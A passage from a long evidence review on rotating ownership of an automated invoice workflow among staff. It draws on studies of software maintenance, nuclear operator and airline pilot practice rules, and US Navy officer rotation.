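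The result for labour flexibility is the strongest of the three and probably the least surprising, since someone who has worked at several tasks can be moved between them, which is close to the definition of "flexible". The result is somewhat encouraging for a company that wants a second person able to cover for the invoice owner. But covering in an ordinary week may require only the routine steps, and knowing those would not be enough to catch a mistake like Citibank's.

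These correlations do not establish that rotation caused anything. Managers may choose quick learners for rotation, in which case competence would lead to rotation. Well-run companies may rotate their staff and also train them well, pay them more and buy better equipment. These explanations could account for all the positive results even if rotation had no effect. Mlekus and Maier found no significant difference between the correlational studies and the ten others, but those ten were so few, and spread over so many outcomes, that the comparison could easily have missed one.

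The knowledge people gain from rotation may also fade. Rotation and learning were much more closely related when researchers measured them at the same time than when they measured learning later. The correlations differed by 0.43, more than any average correlation in the analysis. Lasting knowledge would probably show up more strongly in the later measurements. The comparison covers few studies and combines competence with career success and labour flexibility, so it can't settle whether the knowledge fades. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that rotation would prepare people for a failure months ahead.

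The correlation between rotation and performance also depended on how researchers measured performance. It was 0.18 where people rated the performance of a company or its staff, and practically zero where researchers used objective measures such as company data. Mlekus and Maier had too few objective measures of learning to make the same comparison there, but self-reports could overstate learning too. Six employees who have each owned the invoice workflow may sincerely report that they understand it and be wrong, so the company would be unwise to rely on their reports alone. The small positive correlation for productivity calls for the same caution, and studies of switching costs are a better guide to how much work is lost when a workflow changes owner.

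Rotation may even displace other ways of learning. Mlekus and Maier cite a study of 118 small and medium-sized companies by Antonioli and Della Torre, who found that those with job rotation provided less formal training. They concluded that companies may be using rotation as a substitute. That would be riskiest for people like Amy at AccComp, who had never learned the work, because they would have to learn it during their turn as owner.

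### What a direct test would involve

None of the studies described here measured how well people understood an automated process after taking turns at it. Mlekus and Maier's analysis covers 18 outcomes, including job satisfaction, burnout and innovation, but not this kind of understanding. Parasuraman and his colleagues counted the faults that people caught, but did not ask whether people could explain those faults. Rotation may well preserve understanding, but the case for it still relies on combining findings about other outcomes.

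A large company with 60 offices, each with its own version of the invoice workflow, could test this properly. It could choose 20 at random to keep a permanent owner and 20 to rotate ownership among six people. In the remaining 20, one person would keep the role while five colleagues practised on old cases and ran drills with the software switched off, for as many hours as the rotating staff spent on the workflow. The company could then check whether rotation was a better use of the same hours. Without this third group, a good result might only show that people who spend time on a workflow know more about it than people who don't.

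The company could check each claim in the chain as the year went on. Records of how many exceptions an owner investigated, and what she changed as a result, would show whether she had engaged with the work. At the end of her turn, an examiner could ask her to explain the workflow and predict what would happen if, say, the warehouse records arrived a day late. Six months later, the examiner could ask similar questions without notice. Finally, the company could plant a fault, switch off the software for a day and see who found the cause and who got the urgent suppliers paid. It would have to test people other than the current owner, since rotation is meant to prepare them to help too.

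Such a test would be more useful than one that only showed whether rotation works, because it would also suggest what to change. If former owners did well at the end of their turn but badly six months later, they would need refreshers or shorter gaps between turns. If they already did badly at the end of their turn, more frequent turns would not help until the company gave owners real work to do.

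## What does rotation cost in productivity and quality?

Each time the invoice workflow changes owners, the new owner needs time to learn it, and the outgoing owner has to explain it to her, which takes time away from that person's next job. Even after the new owner has settled in, she has less practice than a permanent owner would, so she will probably be slower at sorting out mismatched invoices and may make more mistakes. She also has less reason to start a repair that will help only after she has left the role.

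Longer turns reduce only some of these problems. Four-month turns would halve the number of handovers a year, but each of the six employees would still do only a sixth of the work over time, so a permanent owner would get about six times as much practice.

How much that matters depends on how fast people improve. *Capturing the Benefits of Worker Specialization* (Madiedo, Chandrasekaran and Salvador) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of a university's IT help service, where staff took 6.7% less time to solve a problem each time their experience doubled. If people improved at the same rate on invoice exceptions, an employee with a sixth of the permanent owner's practice would take about 20% longer on each one, so ten hours of work a week for the owner would take her twelve. The gap would not close over the years, because the permanent owner would keep learning too, and it would be wider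 if people forgot things between turns.

No study described here measured all these losses in a company that rotates owners. Mlekus and Maier found a small positive correlation between rotation and productivity, but it doesn't separate the losses from one another. Most of the better evidence comes from software maintenance, where programmers fix faults in programs already in use.

### Fixing bugs in unfamiliar code

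Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009), in *A Matter of Balance*, followed 88 people through 5,711 maintenance tasks at an offshore software-support operation. Specialisation made people more productive. Variety helped up to a point, but too much could impede learning. People with a balance of specialisation and variety were the most productive.

To measure that balance, the researchers adapted the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to show how far a few firms dominate a market. Lead author Narayanan had set out a version of the calculation two years earlier in a dissertation, *Essays on Operational Productivity and Customer Satisfaction in Offshore Software Projects* (2007). It starts with the share of an engineer's past bugs that came from each module, a part of the program with its own function. Squaring each share and adding up the results gives the index:

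H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

An engineer who has worked on only one module scores 1 on the index. One who has fixed three bugs in each of five modules scores 0.2. One who has also fixed 15 bugs across five modules, but 11 of them in the same module, scores 0.56. Counting modules would give the last two engineers the same score, even though one of them has worked mostly in a single module.

The dissertation also reports the size of the effects. It appears to be an earlier stage of the same research, but it covers 193 engineers and 12,503 bugs at a large Indian software company, so its figures are not those of the 2009 paper. Converting the figures into percentages requires assuming that the model uses the logarithm of debugging time, as the size of the coefficients implies.

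On that assumption, engineers resolved bugs fastest when their index was about 0.51. An engineer with 70% of their past bugs in one module and 10% in each of three others would be close to that. Other things being equal, bugs took about 40% longer at an index of 1 and about 14% longer at 0.2. The 0.51 estimate is imprecise because one of the two coefficients behind it narrowly missed statistical significance. A second version of the model gives a similar picture, in which working on more modules was associated with faster debugging for engineers whose experience was concentrated, but with no detectable difference for those who had already worked widely.

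An invoice owner who spends two months a year on invoices and ten on one other job would score 0.72. An employee who split the year equally among six workflows would score 0.17, well below the turning point of 0.51. That turning point would be a poor target for a finance department, but the comparison suggests that a company can rotate one workflow among six people without scattering anyone's experience very much, whereas rotating every workflow among everyone is riskier.

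Unfamiliar modules slowed new engineers most. In the month after the one in which an engineer first received a bug in an unfamiliar module, debugging took about 12% longer for someone three months into the job and about 5% longer for someone a year in. After about three years at the company, the estimated slowdown was zero. These estimates exclude the month of the first bug, when the slowdown was probably greatest. The pattern suggests that rotation slows work less among people who already know the department's work. At AccComp, Amy would have been slower as a new owner than Sue, who had done the work before.

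Managers at the Indian company chose who worked on which module, so assignments were not random. Narayanan controlled for lasting differences between engineers, but a manager might still have given someone an unfamiliar module because they had a quiet month. Narayanan measured debugging time from assignment to resolution, which took 48 days on average, rather than the hours an engineer spent on a bug. The study provides little evidence about quality because engineers had to reopen fewer than 1.5% of the bugs they had reported as fixed.

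### Short tasks at a Japanese bank

If some variety is good for people, the best time to introduce it may depend on how soon the company needs the benefit. *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012) examined two and a half years of records from the home-loan line at Shinsei Bank in Japan, covering 111 clerks and nearly 600,000 tasks. Clerks read a scanned application on one screen and typed its details into another. The bank had divided the work into 17 stages, and the average task took less than three minutes.

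Specialising within a single day made clerks faster. In Staats and Gino's model, a clerk who had done a hundred tasks at the same stage would be about 3.7% faster than average, compared with about 2.3% for a clerk who had divided the hundred equally among four stages. Clerks also slowed down on the first task after a change of stage, and were still slower than average on the second.

Variety across days helped. Experience of other stages made a clerk's experience of the current stage more valuable, and clerks who had frequently changed stages became quicker at changing, up to a point. The model projects that after 10,000 tasks, a clerk who divided each day among four stages could work 23% faster than one who always worked on the same stage. Staats and Gino recommend a different schedule, which keeps clerks on one stage during the day and moves them between days, but they did not calculate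 the gain from it.

The study is stronger because software assigned the work. It moved the next available clerk to any stage with a backlog, so managers were not reserving variety for their best staff. Staats and Gino checked whether some clerks regularly got more variety than others and found no sign of it. They could not test whether variety caused mistakes, because quality was consistently high.

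The paper also warrants caution because Harvard revoked co-author Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. Those papers reported experiments on behaviour, whereas this one analyses a bank's transaction records, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't establish that the data and analysis are sound. The paper is best used to supplement other evidence, and its 23% figure is not an adequate justification for a rotation scheme.

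Narayanan's research, which uses different data and did not involve Gino, supports the broader claim that some variety helps. It does not test whether the effect of variety differs between a single day and many days. The bank's results, even if correct, concern tasks that a clerk can finish within minutes. An invoice owner who changes roles every two months will lose little from switching between stages within a day, but she has much more to learn and ten months in which to forget it.

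Madiedo and colleagues suggest that experienced managers can reduce the drawbacks of specialisation. They studied 39,162 tasks at a software-services company, carried out by 310 employees under 92 managers. Where the company had little experience of a kind of task, highly specialised workers took 26% less time under managers with a lot of supervisory experience than under those with little. Where the company had plenty of experience, the difference was 9% and not statistically significant. They attribute the benefit to experienced managers being better at keeping bored specialists motivated and noticing when they slack off. If boredom is a company's only reason for rotating people, giving them a more experienced manager might work as well, though it would not give the company a second person who knows the workflow.

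### Which work is expensive to rotate?

Changing jobs reduces productivity less when the old job is related to the new one. *Learning from experience in software development* (Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa, 2007) analysed more than 14 years of work on a telecommunications product. Specialised experience did the most to raise productivity when a developer completed a change alone, while experience of related systems played a larger role when a group completed it. Experience of unrelated systems helped least in both cases.

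The invoice owner's other job should therefore probably be something like purchasing or supplier accounts, where she will use some of the same knowledge, rather than payroll. The company should also measure the department's performance, not just the current owner's, because a new owner may clear exceptions more slowly than her predecessor while the department gets better at resolving cases that involve several people.

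Liu (2025), in *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, challenges the idea that specialisation makes teams more productive. Liu examined 64,400 software teams on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code, from 2017 to 2023. The more specialised teams produced less, did lower-quality work and took longer to resolve users' problems. To better assess whether specialisation caused these differences, Liu used GitHub's introduction of a feature that distributes tasks evenly among team members. The paper is a preliminary draft, and sharing out tasks is not the same as passing on responsibility. Still, its large sample provides evidence against assuming that a company always loses output when it stops people specialising.

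A workflow's complexity is probably a better guide to the cost of rotation than any average. In *How Much Does Software Complexity Matter for Maintenance Productivity?*, Benaroch and Lyytinen (2022) found that changes in a maintenance team's membership and differences in what its members knew both hurt productivity more when the software was complex. They explain that complexity grows exponentially with the number of dependencies between pieces of code and between tasks. In Whitman School of Management's *How Should Companies Best Staff the Teams That Perform Software Maintenance* (2023), Benaroch warns companies against staffing complex systems with whoever is available.

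The effort of handing over a workflow is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a company should rotate it. Complex workflows take more effort to hand over than simple ones, but they would also cause the most trouble if only one person understood them. Anyone could probably learn a simple workflow in an emergency, so there is less need to rotate it.

### Many contributors and more failures

The best-known evidence that dispersed ownership harms quality is *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), a Microsoft study of the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. It measured ownership in several ways, including how many people with little expertise in a component had worked on it and what share of the contributions came from its top contributor. Components without a clear owner tended to have more faults before release and more failures afterwards. Contributions from people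 with little expertise were especially useful for predicting defects, and a model's predictions became much worse when the researchers removed them.

In an explanation reproduced in Bacchelli's lecture slides, *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, the researchers suspected that when many developers contribute and nobody is clearly in charge, people misunderstand one another, pursue different goals and write code that doesn't fit together. The same group's earlier paper, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), had looked beyond Windows and found similar relationships in Eclipse, a program for writing software, and in the Firefox browser, though the effects varied in strength. Foucault and colleagues later repeated the analysis on open-source software, and their results raised doubts about whether ownership affects quality in general.

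The link between contributors and failures in Windows might not be causal. A difficult component is likely to have more faults, and it may also need help from more people. A component that keeps failing may attract developers from other teams to repair it. In both cases, contributors and failures would increase together even if the contributors did no harm.

It is also unclear whether the finding applies to owners who take turns. A measure based on each person's share of a year's changes would not distinguish taking turns from working at the same time. If six people each make a sixth of the year's changes to a piece of software, the top owner's share is 17% whether they all work on it at once or each has sole charge for two months.

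Rotating ownership of a workflow differs a good deal in practice from sharing it. When six people share a workflow, two of them can change the same rule on the same morning, and everyone can assume that someone else is dealing with a failure. Rotation avoids both problems as long as everyone knows whose turn it is. But successive owners can still disagree about what the workflow should do. One may tighten the price check and the next may loosen it, and after a few years nobody can explain why the rules are as they are.

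Rotation also puts someone with little recent practice in charge at the start of every turn. The Microsoft results are most worrying here, since failures were linked to contributors with little expertise. A company could guard against this by having the previous owner check the new owner's changes for the first few weeks. Researchers could use the dates of past changes to separate software with several owners at once from software with one owner after another, then compare the two directly.

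### Problems that outlast a turn

An owner whose turn ends in two months may reasonably decide that some jobs are not worth starting. Suppose merging duplicate supplier records would take six weeks and prevent double payments for years. A permanent owner would do the work and get the benefit, but an owner on a two-month turn would spend most of it on the merge and leave almost all the benefit to her successors.

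Mistakes can also come to light after the responsible owner's turn has ended. If an owner raises the permitted price difference in February and the overpayments appear in May, her successor has to deal with them. The company could hold the earlier owner answerable for the changes she approved even after her turn, or at least tell her how they worked out.

None of these studies measured how much accountability a company loses by rotating owners, and rotation could improve it. An owner who knows a colleague will take over her work in a few weeks has a good reason to write down what she did and not to hide problems.

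People outside the company may value continuity too. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Narayanan found that team stability directly affected customers' satisfaction with long-running software projects, but not with newer ones. Narayanan suggests that customers get to know the engineers and dislike having to start again with someone new. Suppliers with a question about an unpaid invoice may feel the same, although a shared telephone number would solve part of the problem.

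### Handovers and departures

A careful handover is expensive because two people are doing one person's job. Indian software companies do this with "shadow" engineers, who work alongside a team until they can replace someone who is about to leave. Narayanan notes that this duplicates staff in the short term and suggests using it in projects more than two years old, once the team's knowledge is stable enough to pass on. By the same reasoning, a company that has just automated its invoices might wait until the first owner understands the workflow before handing it to anyone else.

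A newcomer also slows down the rest of the team. When one new engineer joined a team of seven, the team's bugs took about 5% longer to resolve the following month, under the same assumption about the model. Newcomers interrupted their colleagues to ask how the company worked, how to reproduce a bug and how to check a fix. A new invoice owner who already works in the department won't need to ask most of those questions, so she should disrupt the team less. She will still have questions for the previous owner, who now has another job to do.

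Narayanan's study suggests that arrivals reduce a team's short-term productivity, but the effect of departures is unclear. The estimated effect of a departure was slightly larger than that of an arrival but much less certain, since only 48 engineers left during the study and 119 joined. Narayanan concludes that arrivals may do more damage than departures, because a team usually has notice of a departure and can prepare for it, but these figures don't really support that conclusion.

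The 2009 paper by Narayanan and colleagues is more useful on departures because they looked at what the departing person knew. They found that a group's productivity depended more on the variety of experience it lost than on the specialised experience. One plausible reason is that someone with varied experience knows how the parts fit together, which colleagues who each know one part cannot easily replace. If so, a company that keeps one permanent owner for each workflow avoids losing productivity to handovers now but risks losing more when one of those owners resigns.

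Rotation reduces that risk because former owners stay in the department and the new owner can ask them for help. The dissertation offers some indirect evidence that having them nearby is useful. Engineers resolved bugs about 4% faster for each additional team member, which Narayanan attributes to colleagues helping one another. However, larger teams may have differed in other ways, and colleagues who have never owned a workflow would not be much help with it.

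Companies may be able to get part of this protection with less disruption by having a colleague review changes. Many software teams use code review, in which a second programmer reads each change before it takes effect. If the invoice owner needed a colleague's approval to change the matching rules, the colleague would learn what the rules were for without taking over the workflow. But the reviewer would learn only about the parts that change, and a workflow that has run smoothly for years might have almost nothing to review.

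## How do nuclear plants and airlines keep operators in practice?

Someone who hands over an invoice workflow may not work on it again for ten months. After a gap like that, a US reactor operator or airline pilot would have to practise under supervision before returning to normal duty. Both industries rotate duties all the time, but only among people already qualified for the work, and rules limit how long they can go without doing it.

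### Who may run a reactor

In the control room of a US nuclear power plant, licensed operators work the reactor's controls. Licensed senior operators direct them and can also work the controls themselves. A plant with one reactor running needs at least two of each on every shift. Trainees may work the controls only while a licensed operator is present and directing them.

*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), sets out the conditions attached to an operator's licence. Each licence covers one facility, and only the controls it specifies. It lasts six years but expires early if the holder leaves the company or no longer needs it for the job. An operator with twenty years' experience who moves to another company's plant therefore needs a new licence, and much of what she knows is specific to the old plant. Likewise, someone who handled invoices elsewhere would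 know why the three documents have to match but not which suppliers appear in the records under two names.

### Seven shifts a quarter

Under 10 CFR 55.53, licensed operators at power plants must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep working in the control room. That is 56 or 60 hours, or about one shift every two weeks. They must hold a post on the crew that requires a licence and be responsible for its duties, so shadowing a colleague does not count.

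An operator who falls short becomes inactive. To return, she must complete at least 40 hours of shift work, directed by a licensed colleague, in the post she is going back to. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures. Someone from the plant must then certify that she has done this and that her qualifications are current.

As written, the rule allows long gaps between shifts. An operator could work her seven shifts in the first week of January and the next seven in the last week of June. She would still count as active after more than five months away from the controls, as long as she kept up with her training.

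Requirements are much lower at reactors that do not generate power, such as university research reactors. Their operators need only four hours a quarter to stay active and six supervised hours to return. These reactors are simpler and can do less harm, so the lower requirements make sense. Those requirements are probably also a better model for a finance department.

The regulation includes no rationale for choosing seven shifts as the minimum. The number seems to reflect a professional judgement that operators should be in the control room about every two weeks. Because every US nuclear power plant has to meet the same minimum, nobody can compare plants with stricter and looser rules to see whether seven is the right number.

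### Training between shifts

Power plants run day and night, so they need several crews. They commonly have five or six, with one in training while the others cover the shifts. An operator then spends about one week in five or six in the classroom and the simulator. A separate fatigue rule in the eCFR limits the shift cycle used for averaging days off to six weeks, which fits this pattern, though the rule is meant to ensure rest.

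The training is part of a requalification programme, which 10 CFR 55.59 requires for as long as someone holds a licence. Each programme lasts up to two years, and the next must follow promptly. Operators must pass a written examination and an annual operating test of whether they understand what to do and can do it. According to inspection guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the written examination takes place every two years, and inspectors should try to observe both the control room and the training each quarter. If an operator fails, the NRC can require more training before she returns to duty.

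The regulation lists 27 operations and failures for operators to practise, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. They practise the other 15, such as responding to a control rod that will not move, every two years. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant, which in practice must include most of the failures, since causing them in a working reactor would be dangerous.

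The NRC can also approve a programme that does not follow the list exactly, if it is based on a "systems approach to training", in which the plant analyses what the job requires, trains people to do it and tests whether they can. This flexibility would suit a finance department too, because the failures worth practising depend on the workflow.

A simulator has to behave like the plant and have similar controls. The rules also let operators practice for emergencies by standing at the plant's real control panel and discussing what they would do, without touching anything. Senior operators get credit for directing someone else's work at the controls, so they may get less hands-on practice than the list suggests.

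Under the standard programme, operators must also know about changes to the plant's design and procedures and regularly review the emergency procedures. AccComp required something similar of only one accountant.

Simulators have been part of these rules for decades. An amendment that took effect in May 1987 introduced requirements for simulator training and operating tests, according to the Federal Register (1994), the official journal of US regulations. But a rule's long life does not prove that it works. Annual tests do solve one of AccComp's problems, because managers find out before a real failure what their staff can do. It is harder to know how much operators would forget without the training, since none of them go without it. The tests may also overstate how well crews would cope with a surprise if the test failures resemble those they have rehearsed.

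These requirements may soon change. In slides from February, the NRC (2026) listed the operator-licensing rules among those it was revising. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), a trade-press article from September, reports that the resulting proposal would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", which is too vague to show whether the seven-shift minimum would remain. The final rule is planned for 31 March 2027, according to *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The NRC has already given operators of newer reactor types more latitude. Under the rules it published for them in March 2026, training still runs in cycles of up to 24 months, but each facility proposes its own examination programme (eCFR).

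### Two pilots, two roles

An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls, a captain and a first officer. For each flight, one is the "pilot flying", who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the "pilot monitoring", who usually handles the radio, checks the instruments and speaks up if something looks wrong. They commonly swap roles on the next flight, but the captain remains in command throughout.

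Having pilots take turns flying is closer to rotating ownership than anything in the nuclear rules, but it differs in important ways. Both pilots have qualified on the aircraft before they start taking turns. The pilot who isn't flying stays in the cockpit and follows the same flight, whereas an employee who has handed on the invoice workflow moves on to other work. The gap between a pilot's turns is often a few hours, not ten months.

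In the US, airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and three landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly (14 CFR 121.439). They can do these in an approved simulator, which matters for long-haul pilots because they make few landings. A pilot who misses the limit must requalify by making three more of each under supervision. European rules are similar. Airline pilots also return to the simulator, typically once or twice a year, to practise emergencies and take tests.

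Exchanging roles gives both pilots some practice at each, but it doesn't ensure that either flies by hand. The pilot flying can spend nearly all of an eight-hour flight supervising the autopilot. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions were suitable, such as when pilots were not busy, and to emphasize it more in training. In 2022 it issued broader guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path. Both documents are advice, so airlines can decide how much manual flying to allow.

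### Sixteen pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots had kept after years of flying with automation. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. On average, the pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours in their careers and 623 in the past year.

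Each pilot spent about five hours in a full simulator at a NASA research centre, flying into Memphis, an airport most had never used. Another 747 pilot, who was working with the researchers, sat in the second seat. He carried out tasks when asked but did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

Casner and colleagues first tested pilots' "hand-eye skills", meaning reading the instruments and steering. The pilots flew with the autopilot on, then steered by hand while following the flight director, a display that indicates which way to steer. Finally, they flew with both systems off, which only two of the 16 said they ever practised at work.

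They did fairly well. On the way to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 8% of occasions with the autopilot, 23% with only the flight director and 15% with neither, but these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant difference came when pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away. They missed the assigned speed on 38% of occasions when following the flight director, with the autothrottle still controlling engine power, but on only 6% without the flight director. Casner and colleagues had already suspected, from errors earlier in the flight, that pilots might not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves with the autopilot off. If so, a half-automated process could be harder to control than one done entirely by hand.

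The pilots had much more trouble with navigation. They usually entered their route in a flight management computer, which tracked the aircraft's position on a map and moved on to each new stage automatically. In the test, they had to navigate by radio beacons instead. All 16 had learned to do this in their original training, but none had practised it recently.

Nearly all the pilots could still tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, but then they lost track of the aircraft's position. Four never descended to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the aircraft's position in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

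For the third test, Casner and colleagues secretly switched off the system that warns pilots of faulty instruments and introduced three faults. The first made one altimeter lag, the second skewed one heading indicator, and the third made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Flew off course or close to a stall | Found the cause |
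|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots noticed the faults more easily than they handled them. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still left their assigned altitude. During the airspeed fault, almost all of them compared the instruments, but this did not help because the readings agreed with one another and were all wrong. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. When the warning first went off, most lowered the nose, but only five of the 16 added engine power.

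### Which skills lasted?

The pilots kept the skills that look hardest to an outsider but struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. The skills they struggled with are the closest to end-to-end understanding. AccComp's accountants had likewise lost track of a step that software had been handling.

An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe found the same pattern in pilots who had stopped flying for four months. Their own study is more relevant to automation because its pilots had kept flying. But it has no earlier test of the same people and no comparison group that still navigated by hand, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults, and three of the 16 did not recall getting much training in it when they first learned to fly. The error rates also overstate the danger on a real flight,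 where a second pilot would probably have caught some of the mistakes.

About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that the weaker pilots may have stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating. This is plausible, but with so few pilots, the correlation with navigation errors could easily be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.8. Pilots who daydream in a simulator may also be worse at navigating for some other reason.

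A larger study was less reassuring about hand-eye skills. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. Pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so the gap may have other causes. Still, the study had about eight times as many pilots as Casner's and measured how precisely they steered, while Casner's team counted only large deviations and would have missed modest losses. The two results are compatible if pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise but stay within safe limits.

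### What the practice rules miss

The airline minimum of three take-offs and landings covers the skills that seemed to last best in Casner's experiment. A pilot could meet it without diagnosing a fault or navigating without the computer. Much manual flying on ordinary flights also leaves these skills unpractised. A pilot who turns off the autopilot for ten minutes in clear weather, while the computer still shows the route on a map, practises steering but not keeping track of the flight. The FAA's advice is sensible given Haslbeck and Hoermann's results, but it does not do enough about the more serious weakness in diagnosing faults and keeping track of the flight.

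For private flying, the evidence and the rules match better. Casner and colleagues point out that US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good weather, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments, which takes more thought. They credit early research on forgetting for this difference. That research supports a shorter limit for instrument flying but does not show that six months is exactly right. (How fast different skills fade matters for the length of an owner's turn, too.)

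Whether simulator training fills the gap seems to depend on what pilots practise. Seven of the 16 said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three faults no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines practise a few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those failures but not to work out a new one. Seven people are too few to prove that the training had no effect, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a yearly drill prepares people for problems it doesn't cover.

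Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosis, and think ordinary computers might be good enough for it. The study they cite tested how well training on a personal computer carried over to flying, so it is only indirect evidence that practice on a computer can stop people forgetting. They also suggest that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but are unsure whether people can do this for long when the system hardly ever fails. Bainbridge had raised the same doubt three decades earlier.

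None of these studies tested whether exchanging roles helps. The pilots in Casner's study presumably exchanged roles at work, as other airline pilots do, and most still made navigation errors. This suggests that taking turns is not enough if the computer always does the navigating.

### What a finance department could copy

The power-plant minimum of 56 hours a quarter would be too high for the invoice workflow. If the workflow takes ten hours a week, it provides about 130 hours of work a quarter, which is enough to keep two people active, not six. Requiring 40 supervised hours from each returning owner would also be impractical, since those hours would take up half of a two-month turn.

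The research-reactor figures would fit much better, since six people doing four hours a quarter would need only 24 of the 130 hours. The current owner could do most of the work while each former owner came back for one afternoon a quarter to clear exceptions by hand. Six supervised hours at the start of a turn would take less than a week of that turn. This schedule would also shorten the longest gap in practice from ten months to less than six, or to about three if the afternoons were evenly spaced. However, nobody has shown that four hours a quarter is enough for invoices, and this evidence doesn't show that it is enough for research reactors.

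Practising failures should be cheaper in an office than in a nuclear plant or cockpit. The company could run a copy of the software on last year's invoices and insert faults, changing them each time so that people had to investigate rather than remember the answer. One fault should make all the documents agree but be wrong, like the airspeed readings in the simulator. For example, someone could enter a unit price ten times too high in the shared product list, so that the purchase order and the invoice matched at the wrong amount. If a copy was too expensive to build, the six employees could talk through a failure at their desks, as reactor operators do at the control panel.

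Nuclear plants and airlines also get much of their operators' practice from work they would be paying for anyway, since a reactor that runs all night needs several crews and an airliner needs two pilots. A finance department lacks this advantage. A company that automates its invoices to save staff time has to use some of the saved time to keep six people in practice. Its managers will be tempted to skip the quarterly practice afternoon when everyone is busy, and no inspector will check whether it took place.

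New people would be the hardest part of a rotation to get right. Neither industry puts people in critical posts to learn the basics, and the US Navy and Japan's nuclear regulator both drew criticism for rotations that left them short of expertise. An employee like Sue at AccComp, who once did the work by hand, might need only the supervised hours before her turn. Someone like Amy, who never did, should first have to clear ordinary invoices by hand and diagnose a few planted faults. Until she could do both, another employee would have to remain the owner.

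## When has rotation weakened expertise?

Many of the US Navy's surface warfare officers think job rotation leaves them without enough expertise. These officers drive the Navy's surface ships, manage the equipment on board and lead the crews. They move between departments and types of ship because the Navy wants its captains to understand the whole ship. A junior officer may look after part of the engine room in her first posting and a weapons team on another ship in her second. These postings are far longer than an invoice owner's two months.

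Congress created this career path in 1899, when it merged the Navy's engineers with the officers who commanded its ships. In 2017, collisions involving two destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, killed 17 sailors. The Navy's reviews found that problems with officers' careers and training had contributed to the collisions. Congress then told its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the career path and compare it with those of foreign navies.

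### Navies that specialise

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) covers eight other groups of officers: those in the French, Italian, Japanese, South Korean and British navies, and American submariners, naval aviators and Coast Guard officers. All eight specialise for at least part of their careers, mostly by department. Japanese and South Korean officers and American submariners rotate while junior and specialise later. British engineering officers specialise from the start and never command a ship.

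GAO compared career rules, training and retention but not collision rates, so its comparison can't show that specialists are safer. Even if they are, better training may be the reason. A British officer must spend at least 600 hours directing a ship's movements, in postings set aside for training, before taking the ship-driving examination. American officers learn at sea alongside their other duties. The US Navy could adopt the 600-hour requirement without abolishing rotation.

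Specialising also had a drawback. The British and Italian navies had trouble keeping engineers, who had fewer chances of promotion and could find good jobs elsewhere. The French navy and the US Coast Guard let engineers pursue command, and they reported the highest retention of the organisations GAO reviewed, though neither attributed this entirely to its career path.

### Four to one

Between August and October 2020, GAO surveyed a random sample of 852 of 8,606 surface officers, and 351 replied. Junior officers and women were less likely to respond, so GAO weighted the answers to match the whole population. It estimated that 65% of officers thought specialised careers would best prepare them for their duties, while 16% preferred the existing career path. The often-quoted ratio of four to one comes from these estimates.

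The margin was narrower among senior officers, at 54% to 26%. They have seen more of the job, but they also stayed and did well under the existing system, so their view isn't obviously more reliable.

The survey measured officers' opinions, which may partly reflect what they want for themselves. Only 22% of those who had not commanded a ship wanted to, and 37% of all surface officers would have chosen a specialised career that did not lead to command. GAO also asked officers to assume they could still advance whichever path they took, which removes the main drawback British engineers faced.

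Of the 203 respondents who favoured specialising, 76 said that officers do better by mastering one department than by trying to learn everything. Another 30 complained of too little experience in some departments or long gaps between one spell and the next. One officer told GAO that someone could qualify to drive a ship as an ensign, the most junior officer rank, and never drive one again. An invoice owner who waits ten months for her next turn has the same problem on a smaller scale.

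### Eighteen trainees on one ship

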